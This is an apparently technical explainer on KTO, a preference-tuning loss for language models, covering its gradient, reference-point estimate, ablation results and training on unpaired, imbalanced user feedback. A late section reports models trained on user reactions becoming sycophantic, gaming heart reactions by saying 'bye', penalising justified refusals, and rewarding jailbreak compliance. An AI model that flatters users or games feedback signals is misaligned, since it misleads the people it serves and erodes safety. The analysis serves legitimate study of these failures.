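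For any one answer, KTO's curve is symmetrical. With $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1, a good answer gains 0.23 in value when it rises 10 nats above the reference point and loses 0.23 when it falls 10 nats below. Changing the weight stretches both sides equally. The 1992 curve has a kink at the reference point because of loss aversion, and no setting of KTO's two weights reproduces it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recover a kind of loss aversion by treating desirable answers as gains and undesirable ones as losses. KTO is then loss-averse when $\lambda_U>\lambda_D$ and loss-neutral when the weights are equal. Both weights default to 1, so KTO lacks loss aversion, the best-known finding of prospect theory, unless a developer adds it. The range that the paper first recommended leans slightly towards desirable answers. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an implementation of KTO in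 the open-source library TRL, describes the weighting as asymmetric to reflect human loss aversion, but it also lists both defaults as 1. In practice, the weights mainly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

### The gradient

Differentiating the loss gives the update that each example contributes. Write $z=r_\theta(x,y)-z_0$ for the answer's distance from the reference point, and let $d(y)$ be −1 for a desirable answer and +1 for an undesirable one. Then

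$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[d(y)\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big].$$

The final term, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, is the direction that moves the parameters to make the answer more probable. Training steps down the gradient, so a good answer moves the parameters in that direction and a bad answer moves them the opposite way. Everything between $d(y)$ and the final term is a positive number, the gradient factor, which scales the update.

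The gradient factor is the slope of the logistic curve times the label weight. It peaks at $\lambda_y\beta/4$ when the answer is at the reference point and falls towards zero on both sides. KTO therefore barely updates on a good answer that is already far more probable than before, as expected, but it also barely updates on a good answer that training has made far less probable.

In DPO, the factor is instead $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected one's. It rises towards its maximum of $\beta$ as the policy ranks a pair more wrongly, so the worst mistakes get the most weight. KTO gives the most weight to answers that training has not yet moved much in either direction. Because KTO ignores the worst mistakes, it can protect a model from wrong labels, but the model may never learn difficult examples that are correctly labelled.

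### The ideal reference point

DPO compares each preferred answer with one rejected answer. KTO has no rejected answer to use, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that a person judges an answer against everything the model might have written in its place. The reference point is then the average implied reward of the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model:

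$$z_0=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big]=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y'|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\big).$$

Because these answers all belong to one prompt, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and under the best policy for a true reward $r$

$$\beta\big(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0\big)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

The argument of the logistic function would then be the answer's true reward minus the average reward of the model's answers to that prompt. GRPO's advantage is similar, but it uses the average reward of a sampled group of answers instead of the full average.

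Calculating this average requires generating answers from the policy throughout training, which offline losses are largely meant to avoid. KTO therefore replaces the ideal reference point with an estimate that doesn't require generating new text.

### Estimating it from mismatched pairs

The estimate reuses the answers in the microbatch, the small set of examples that a device processes together. KTO shifts the answers by one place, so that each prompt $x_i$ meets the answer to a different prompt. A microbatch of $m$ examples yields the pairs $(x_1,y_2),(x_2,y_3),\dots,(x_m,y_1)$, and the estimate is

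$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{r_\theta(x_1,y_2)+r_\theta(x_2,y_3)+\dots+r_\theta(x_m,y_1)}{m}\Big).$$

All the examples in the microbatch share the result. One of these pairs might be a request for a bread recipe followed by five suggestions for reviving a stalled career. Neither model is likely to write that response to that request, but both assign it a probability, and the log ratio measures how much training has changed that probability.

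The mismatched pairs are poor samples from the policy, since the policy didn't write the answers and the answers don't fit the prompts. They are still useful because they measure how much more probable training has made this sort of text regardless of the prompt. If training adds 2 nats to the log probability of every answer with a polite opening, and all the answers in a microbatch have one, the implied rewards and the mismatched log ratios both rise by 2 nats, so no answer moves relative to the reference point. If the policy instead learns to give concrete suggestions when asked for career advice, the matched log ratio rises and the mismatched one should stay about where it was, so only this second kind of learning lowers the loss on good answers.

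Ethayarajh and colleagues give a similar intuition for why KTO works. They argue that if the model raises the reward of a good answer in a generic way, the KL term rises too and the loss does not improve, so the model is forced to learn what specifically makes the answer good. "Forced" is too strong, because the reference point affects only the size of each update. After a generic improvement, the gradient factor is as large as before, and the good answer still produces updates in the same direction. The pressure to learn something more specific has to come from other examples, especially bad answers that share the same generic features and produce updates against them.

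Subtracting a shared reference point also does not fully cancel $\beta\log Z(x)$, because that term differs from prompt to prompt and the reference point is an average over several prompts. The first version of the paper in effect assumed that the term averages zero across prompts, but even then it remains in each answer's score. KTO can thus treat an answer as a gain or a loss partly because of its prompt, which DPO's subtraction rules out.

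Microbatch size matters more here than in most losses. With one example, the shift pairs the prompt with its own answer. Whenever that answer's implied reward is positive, the reference point equals it, and the loss stays at 0.5 however much the answer improves. Hugging Face's trainer therefore rejects a batch size of 1 per device when it has to estimate the KL term, and Hugging Face recommends at least 4. Developers often imitate a larger batch by adding up gradients from several small ones before updating the parameters, but this does not improve the estimate, because each small batch uses its own reference point. Training on several devices helps because Hugging Face's code averages the mismatched log ratios across all of them.

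### The clamp and the bias

The average over mismatched pairs can be negative because its answers do not come from the policy. KTO replaces any negative average with zero, since a true KL divergence is never negative.

The clamp biases the estimate upwards relative to the unclamped average of mismatched pairs. If the raw average is +2 in half the microbatches and −2 in the other half, its mean is 0, but the clamped values are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. In exchange, the estimate varies less between microbatches, and in this example its variance falls from 4 to 1. Despite the upward bias, the estimate can still be far below the ideal KL divergence, since the policy may have moved a great deal of probability onto answers that appear nowhere in the data.

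Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the biased estimate on psychological grounds. They argue that a person's reference point probably depends less on the full distribution of possible answers than on the availability heuristic, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind, such as recently rated answers. That is a fair reason not to insist on the exact KL divergence, but it gives little support to this particular substitute. The answers in a microbatch may come from four people who never saw each other's examples, and none of them ever read a mismatched pair.

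The clamp also affects the two labels differently. A reference point above zero raises the loss for good answers and lowers it for bad ones, so a good answer has to rise further than a bad answer has to fall before the loss levels off. With a reference point of 2 nats, a good answer at 12 and a bad answer at −8 are both 10 nats from the reference point in the desired direction.

### No backpropagation through the reference point

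The estimate $\hat z_0$ depends on the policy's parameters, but KTO treats it as a constant during each update and does not backpropagate through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that this makes training much more stable.

The formula suggests why passing gradients through the reference point would do harm. The loss on a bad answer falls when its implied reward drops or when the reference point rises. With a full gradient, each bad answer would therefore train the policy to make mismatched answers more probable, such as career advice in reply to a request for a recipe. Good answers would push the other way, so the net effect would depend on the balance of labels in each microbatch. Holding the estimate of the reference point fixed removes this effect.

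It also means that KTO does not penalise KL divergence as RLHF does. The penalty in RLHF has its own gradient, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model, whereas the KL estimate in KTO only shifts the logistic curve left or right, changing the range of implied rewards over which examples have much effect.

### When the reference point can be zero

Estimating the reference point requires running both the policy and the reference model on the mismatched pairs as well as the real ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can skip this and set $z_0=0$ in the common case where the reference model has gone through SFT on data that included KTO's desirable answers. That model has already learned the distribution of the data, so when KTO lowers the probability of bad answers, the policy tends to shift that probability to answers outside the dataset. The mismatched pairs contain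 only answers from the dataset, so the estimate computed from them quickly approaches zero.

After SFT on the same data, the estimate approaches zero, but the ideal reference point may still be large because the policy may have moved a long way in places that the data do not cover. Setting $z_0=0$ therefore saves computation without changing KTO's behavior, but this does not show that zero is the right reference point. Without earlier SFT, or after SFT on different data, the estimate is still necessary.

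Hugging Face also offers a related loss that always leaves out the KL term. The documentation recommends this loss when developers believe the desirable answers are better than the model's usual output.

### A worked batch

Take a microbatch of four examples, with $\beta=0.1$ and both weights at 1. The four mismatched pairs have log ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2 nats. Their average is $8/4=2$, which is positive, so the clamp has no effect and the reference point is 2 nats. The actual answers and their labels give the following results:

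| Label | Implied reward $r_\theta$ | Distance $z$ from the reference point | Value | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0197 |
| Bad | −8 | −10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0197 |
| Good | −38 | −40 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.0018 |
| Bad | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |

For the good answer at 12 nats, $\beta z=0.1\times10=1$ and $\sigma(1)=0.731$, so the loss is $1-0.731=0.269$. The bad answer at −8 nats is 10 nats below the reference point. KTO reverses the subtraction for bad answers, so this loss is also 0.269. The average loss over the batch is 0.505.

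The good answer at −38 nats has nearly the highest loss possible, yet its gradient factor is about eleven times smaller than that of the good answer at 12 nats. The policy has made this answer much less likely, probably because of updates from other examples, and KTO now does very little to raise its probability again. DPO with the same $\beta$ would give a pair with a margin of −40 nats a factor of 0.098, nearly four times the 0.027 it would give a pair with a margin of 10 nats.

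The bad answer at exactly 2 nats produces the strongest push. Its log-probability has risen since training began by the same amount as the average for the mismatched pairs.

If the reference point were zero, the loss on the first good answer would fall from 0.269 to 0.231, and the loss on the bad answer at −8 would rise to 0.310. These changes are small because a shift of 2 nats is small on a curve that rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 over 10 nats.

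### Changing the shape of the value function

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by removing or replacing them one at a time. They started from Zephyr-SFT, which is the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B after SFT on the UltraChat dataset, and trained each variant for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. They evaluated the variants on GSM8K (school mathematics); BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks); TydiQA (question answering in several languages); and AlpacaEval 2 (win rate as judged by GPT-4 Turbo). The average also includes MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming).

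| Variant | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH but made little difference to the win rate. SFT and KTO used different data here, so estimating the reference point should matter, and it seems to have had a modest effect.

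The concave variant minimises $-\log\sigma$ instead of $1-\sigma$. It treats successful examples much as standard KTO does, but its gradient stays large on failures. In the worked batch, the good answer at −38 nats would have a gradient factor of 0.098 instead of 0.0018 and would influence the update more than any other answer. This variant lost 11 points on GSM8K, more than 9 on BBH, and most of the gain in win rate. These results are the best evidence in the table that the logistic curve's flat lower tail, which corresponds to diminishing sensitivity to losses, helps.

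With a linear value function, the gradient factor is constant. Training keeps raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones with the same strength throughout, so the probability of a bad answer can fall without limit. The reference point has no effect, because it acts only through the slope of the value function, which is now the same everywhere. BBH fell to 6.1, far below the score after SFT alone. The failure is not unique to KTO, since Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate when they removed the weighting from DPO's gradient. But GSM8K stayed at 42.0, slightly better than SFT, and the win rate was 10.3, so the model had not lost all its abilities. BBH counts only exact matches, so a model that stopped giving answers in the expected form would score very badly on it.

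The ranking is less consistent on TydiQA, where standard KTO scored 5 points below SFT and the concave variant slightly above it. The table reports one score per variant and no error bars. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a 200-question test. If that was the test size, sampling error alone would be about 3.5 points on each score. That is enough to explain the effect of the reference point on GSM8K, but it would not easily explain the 11-point effect of the concave curve.

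These results are also weaker evidence about the 1992 function than they may seem, because none of the variants used its power curve. With an exponent of 0.88, that curve is much closer to the straight line that did worst than to the logistic curve that did best. Strong saturation helped, and the 1992 function has very little of it.

### Changing beta

A smaller experiment varied $\beta$ and trained on desirable answers only, the same data that SFT would use:

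| Benchmark | SFT | KTO, $\beta=0.1$ | KTO, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval | 54.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| BBH | 33.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| TydiQA | 25.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Average | 29.7 | 31.1 | 29.6 |

With $\beta=0.01$, KTO behaved almost exactly like SFT on everything except AlpacaEval 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to the weaker tie to the reference model. The gradient gives a more precise explanation. When $\beta$ is very small, $\beta z$ stays near zero for every answer, so the gradient factor is always close to $\lambda_D\beta/4$. Each answer then contributes the SFT gradient multiplied by the same constant, which the usual optimisers largely cancel by scaling each step to the size of recent gradients.

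At $\beta=0.1$ the curve bends within the range that training reaches, so answers that have already become more probable count for less. GSM8K rose from 1.0 to 12.5 but BBH fell by almost 4 points, so these results hardly settle which value of $\beta$ is better. The GSM8K scores are also so much lower than in the experiments on value shape that the two tables cannot be compared. The comparison does establish that, in the limiting case with no bad examples and no saturation, KTO reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

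### Valuing text like money

KTO's value function is based on Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a function for monetary gains and losses is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive text quality, and leave open which value function would describe that perception best.

The scale of the outcome is a bigger obstacle than the shape of the curve. The students in those experiments knew how many dollars each option offered. A person reading a language model's answer sees the words but not their probability before or after training. The answer's log-probability can rise by 12 nats while its text stays the same. The label records what the reader thought of the text, but the value function applies to a quantity the reader never sees, and no experiment with human readers connects the two.

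A defender of KTO can reply that the value function describes how satisfied a person would be with the model, not with a single answer. People want a model to produce good answers more often and bad answers less often, and they would plausibly care less about each further improvement. This justifies a curve that rises and then flattens, but it doesn't justify measuring improvement in nats. It also doesn't explain why someone should hardly mind whether a good answer has become 40 or 50 nats less probable.

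The ablations don't show that the value function describes human judgment either. GSM8K and BBH score answers against a key, without human judgment, so good results on them show only that the function works well as a training loss. Statisticians can explain such results without psychology, because a bounded loss limits the influence of outlying examples, which helps whenever some of the data are wrong.

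Liu and colleagues later made a similar assumption, that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as those of monetary gambles. They did so because nobody can feasibly measure perceived probabilities over so many possible outputs. Measuring the value of text looks more feasible. Researchers could ask people how much better one answer is than another, or what they would give up to get it, and fit a curve to the replies, as Tversky and Kahneman did with sure amounts of money. Such a study would have to use an outcome that readers can perceive, so it couldn't use the implied reward.

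## Unpaired and imbalanced feedback

A user who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer rates that answer without comparing it to another. Such feedback also tends to contain unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. KTO can train on this unpaired, imbalanced feedback, although most of the evidence that it works well on such feedback comes from preference data with some of the answers removed.

### One thumbs-up in DPO, PPO and KTO

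If a user approves of one list of career suggestions and nobody rates any other answer to that prompt, DPO can't learn from the approval, because its loss needs the reward of a rejected answer to subtract. A developer could generate a second answer and label it as rejected, but the model would be learning from a judgment that nobody made.

PPO can use the verdict through a reward model. Instead of fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pairs, the developer trains a classifier $p_\phi(x,y)$ to predict the probability that a user will approve of an answer. With $s=1$ for approval and $s=0$ otherwise, the loss is the binary cross-entropy

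$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[s\log p_\phi(x,y)+(1-s)\log(1-p_\phi(x,y))\big].$$

PPO then rewards newly generated answers according to the classifier's score. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a classifier from users' reactions to Meta's AI chatbot. Instead of PPO, they used a simpler method that generates four answers to a prompt and trains the policy on the one with the highest score. The classifier serves as the reward model in both methods.

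A classifier can score answers that no user has seen, so a few labels can guide many updates. It can also score those answers wrongly, and training will then reinforce its mistakes. KTO has no classifier, so the model learns only from answers that somebody rated. The same is true of other losses, such as Binary Classifier Optimization, which *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares with KTO.

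### Turning pairs and ratings into labels

Most public feedback datasets used in research contain preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues converted them by labelling every preferred answer desirable and every rejected answer undesirable, which turned $n$ pairs into $2n$ examples. They call this a naive assumption, made for simplicity, and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

The conversion is naive because a preference records only which answer is better. If answer A contains six good suggestions and answer B contains five, the split labels B undesirable, and KTO lowers B's probability just as it would for a useless answer. If both answers are poor, KTO still raises the probability of the better one. DPO, by contrast, can raise or lower the probability of both answers, as long as the gap between them grows.

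Splitting pairs into separate labels loses less information when labellers rank several answers. Four answers ranked a, b, c, d make six pairs, which split into twelve labels. Answer a gets three good labels, b gets two good and one bad, c gets one good and two bad, and d gets three bad. With equal weights, a good label and a bad label on the same answer produce equal and opposite updates, as long as the policy and the reference point have not changed in between. The net update is then three steps up for a, one up for b, one down for c and three down for d, which preserves the order. Keeping only one random label per answer loses this order, and b, the second-best answer, has a one-in-three chance of being labelled bad.

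Converting star ratings into good and bad labels requires a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating four and five stars as good and one and two stars as bad, which leaves three-star answers unlabeled. The threshold erases the difference between four and five stars, and it treats a three from a strict rater the same as a three from a generous one. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose weighting extreme scores more heavily to recover some of the detail. For instance, a developer could weight each answer by its distance from three stars, so that a five-star answer counts twice as much as a four-star one.

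A threshold can also be relative. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), simulated users score every message in a conversation. The researchers add up each conversation's scores, select the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, and train with KTO on the model's replies from both groups. Each reply gets its conversation's label, so a poor reply in a high-scoring conversation becomes a good example. Replies from the lowest-scoring conversations are labeled bad even if the users were satisfied.

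### Weights for unequal numbers

If bad answers greatly outnumber good ones, the updates against bad answers will dominate training. KTO's two label weights can correct for this. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}.$$

Take 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones. If $\lambda_U$ stays at 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15:

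| $\lambda_D$ | Total weight of good answers | Total weight of bad answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 13.33 | 13,330 | 10,000 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda_D=10$, the gradient factor at the start of training is 0.25 for each good answer and 0.025 for each bad one, so the two groups begin with equal total influence.

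Increasing the weight on good answers cannot make them more varied. A random batch of 32 from this dataset contains about three good answers on average, and about one batch in 21 contains none. With $\lambda_D=10$, those three answers have roughly as much influence as the other 29 combined, so any peculiarity they share strongly affects the update.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found the recommended range by experiment, and the best ratio within it depended on the data. A ratio of 4:3 in favour of good answers worked best on imbalanced samples from their mixture of SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, whichever label was in the minority, while 1:1 worked best on imbalanced samples from UltraFeedback.

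They also varied $\lambda_D$ on the full UltraFeedback data, which has equal numbers of good and bad answers, with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1:

| $\lambda_D$ | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Equal weights gave the best score on every benchmark except HumanEval. A weight of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by 7 points, while 0.75, which is outside the range, lowered it by only 2. These differences are uncertain because each setting has only one score. Still, the table is clearer evidence for balancing the two labels than for favouring the good ones.

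### Class weights or loss aversion

The setting $\lambda_D=0.5$ weights good answers less than bad ones, as prospect theory would suggest, and is the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, but it has by far the worst BBH score. The recommended range leans towards weighting good answers more. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that on most benchmarks producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones.

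The rule is easier to understand as ordinary class weighting, which practitioners use when one label is much rarer than another. If the example is reversed, with 10,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, then $\lambda_D=1$ requires a $\lambda_U$ between 6.7 and 10. By the paper's definition, KTO is now strongly loss-averse, whereas it was strongly gain-seeking in the original example, even though only the numbers of good and bad answers have changed. An attitude to losses therefore can't be inferred from the individual weights, but only, if at all, from the ratio of the total weights on good and bad answers, whose recommended range runs from neutral to slightly gain-seeking.

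Ethayarajh and colleagues allow exceptions to the rule. For tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output, they say that giving bad answers the larger total weight may work better. With 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, $\lambda_D=5$ would do this, giving a good-to-bad weight ratio of 0.5. The suggestion is plausible, but they do not report testing it. For future work, they also propose giving a good answer more weight when its implied reward is below the reference point than when it is above. That would be much closer to loss aversion in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

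### Training on thinned preference data

KTO's results on split pairs might depend partly on the pairing, since every bad answer still has a good counterpart somewhere in the data. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the good answers before training Llama-7B, and kept all the bad ones. In the most extreme case, they removed 90% of the good answers, which left only about one bad answer in ten with its counterpart and reduced the total number of answers by 45%. They set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to restore the 4:3 ratio. KTO still matched or outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

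This is good evidence that KTO does not need both halves of a pair. It is weaker evidence that KTO produces a high-quality model, because DPO barely improved on SFT at this size. In the runs that began with SFT, the SFT targets were a subset of the preferred answers, so the model would already have learned from some of the preferred answers that the experiment later discarded.

A second experiment removed pairs entirely by keeping one answer per prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, whose contributors wrote their answers independently of one another. Keeping one answer per prompt cut the data by 72%, which implies about 3.6 labelled answers per prompt beforehand. GPT-4 then compared each model's output with the SFT target:

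| Model | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without alignment | 52.5% | ±3.7 |
| With DPO | 60.0% | ±3.7 |
| With KTO, all answers | 65.2% | ±3.6 |
| With KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | ±3.6 |
| Official Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.1% | ±3.1 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO trained on one answer per prompt still outperforms DPO, but the gap is only 3.1 points and the intervals overlap widely. If the two sets of judgments were independent, the gap would be about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The finding that KTO lost little performance when its data was cut by almost three quarters is more secure.

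The same experiment on UltraFeedback halved the data. KTO's average over six benchmarks fell only from 39.9 to 39.7, compared with 36.1 for DPO on full pairs. Some individual scores changed more, with GSM8K falling by 3.5 points and BBH by 2.7, while TydiQA rose by 6.5.

In the most extreme case of imbalance, the data contain no bad answers. The weighting rule then no longer applies, and KTO with a small $\beta$ does little more than SFT, as the test of different $\beta$ values showed. KTO's advantage over SFT on unpaired feedback therefore depends heavily on having some bad answers in the data.

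None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from users. The labellers had compared two answers, even though the preferred one was later removed from the training data. A "bad" label in this data therefore means "worse than another answer to the same prompt", whereas a user who clicks thumbs-down has normally seen only one answer and may be judging it against a private expectation. Random thinning also leaves a representative sample of the good answers. In the slides *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, Ethayarajh argues that handling imbalance makes KTO "more tolerant of production environments", but production data also differ from a thinned preference set in other ways.

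### Feedback from real conversations

Users often express approval or disapproval in their next message, without clicking anything. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used a language model to find such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They extracted about 174,000 examples, with roughly 15 times as many negative as positive. Their explanation is that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit. Under KTO's rule, $\lambda_D$ would be 15 to 22.5 on such data.

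The labels were rough. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked the extraction against conversations they had annotated by hand, only 43% of the extracted remarks matched their annotations, though they considered many of the mismatches debatable. Their negative class also included requests for clarification, which they describe as falling between praise and the other complaints.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained KTO on feedback of this kind from LMSYS and from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers:

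| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

Mistral improved, especially with WildChat, but it started from a very low level. Vicuna, already a capable chat model, gained almost nothing on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. SFT on randomly chosen prompts with new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, did better in every column, but that comparison favours SFT because its training answers were better.

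The mixed results may come from the labels as much as from KTO. GPT-4o-mini labelled users' messages as positive, negative or no feedback, and its labels matched the researchers' annotations only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. Even correct labels could be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that users tended to praise a model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the low-quality prompts that led to praise were attempts to bypass the model's safety training. KTO would treat each successful attempt as a desirable example.

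Reactions that users click have a similar problem. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "Love" (heart emoji) reaction. They labelled these messages 1 and all others 0, so most zeros meant only that the user hadn't reacted, which doesn't imply disapproval. They raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% by sampling them more often, which addresses the same imbalance as KTO's weights. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often marked a friendly goodbye. The resulting classifier sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering out unsafe examples helped only slightly.

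Han and colleagues combined the classifier's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the models on live users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower than the baseline's. It also learned to say "bye" more often. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data, and their share of the model's replies rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. With a third of that weight on hearts, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by only 4%. Binary user feedback was therefore useful when given moderate weight alongside other objectives. KTO has no separate term for safety or helpfulness, so a developer who uses it to train a model on reactions would have to balance these objectives through the examples and their weights.

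In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update included several other changes, and OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, so the case does not isolate the effect of thumbs or show how KTO would have fared. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations on Claude.ai, also suggests that thumbs can favour agreeable answers. It reports a higher share of thumbs-up in conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions than in the baseline. The assistant most commonly distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought.

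### Who chooses to rate

The people who rate answers are not a random sample, even if every rating is sincere and sensible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes feedback as missing not at random, meaning that whether a user rates an answer depends on how good the answer was. Delighted users rate more often than indifferent ones, and disappointed users rate most often.

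Suppose 80% of 10,000 answers satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, an apparent approval rate of 29%. The counts would be the same if only half the answers were satisfactory and the response rates were 1.6% and 4%, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which is true.

Morandi and Viswanathan measured the size of such errors by simulation. They treated GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback as the true quality and generated ratings with varying bias by topic and sentiment. Across bias ratios from 1:1 to 30:1, the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic and included rough prior knowledge of response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Similar models without that prior knowledge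 were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan chose the biases themselves, so these figures show how large the errors can become but not their usual size. They also cite a real deployment where apparent quality was 34% and estimated true quality was 83%, but the source is their own earlier publication.

They aimed to estimate average quality, which KTO does not require. In the example above, KTO's rule would set $\lambda_D$ between 2.5 and 3.75 and balance the two labels regardless of the true approval rate. But the rule gives every good answer the same weight. If people seeking companionship rate one answer in 100 and programmers rate one in 1,000, companionship will be overrepresented tenfold relative to programming among the rated answers, both before and after the correction.

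Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that more complex weights could be used for importance sampling, which reweights examples to resemble a different population. A developer who knows how many conversations each topic has could count each programmer's rating ten times as much. That would correct the mix of topics, but the ratings within each topic would still come disproportionately from people with strong reactions. Correcting for that requires evidence about the people who didn't leave ratings, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

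## Arguments that KTO should outperform DPO on the same data

Splitting preference pairs into good and bad labels discards the record of which answers were compared and adds nothing new, so KTO has no more information to learn from than DPO. KTO still did as well as DPO or better in the experiments of Ethayarajh and colleagues. They attribute part of this to KTO using data more efficiently, but on UltraFeedback KTO kept its lead even when it was trained on only one answer from each pair. They also argue that KTO does well because it ignores examples that are probably mislabelled, is designed to maximise human value instead of the likelihood of preferences, and handles disagreement between people better.

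### Ignoring answers that look mislabelled

Proposition 4.1 of the KTO paper states that KTO's updates approach zero for answers far from the reference point. A revised version of the paper adds the condition that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded. This condition is mild because KTO's gradient factor shrinks exponentially, so only exponential growth in the log-probability gradient could offset it.

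Suppose a labeller marks a wrong answer to a sum as desirable. Other examples teach the model to do such sums correctly, and the wrong answer falls to 40 nats below the reference point. With $\beta=0.1$, its scaled distance is −4. Without the constant $\beta$ that both methods share, and with label weights of 1, the gradient factors are

$$\text{KTO: }\sigma(-4)\big(1-\sigma(-4)\big)\approx0.018,\qquad\text{DPO: }\sigma(4)\approx0.98,$$

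where DPO's figure is for a pair with a scaled margin of −4. At the start of training the factors are 0.25 and 0.5. KTO has therefore cut the influence of the bad label by 93%, while DPO has almost doubled it.

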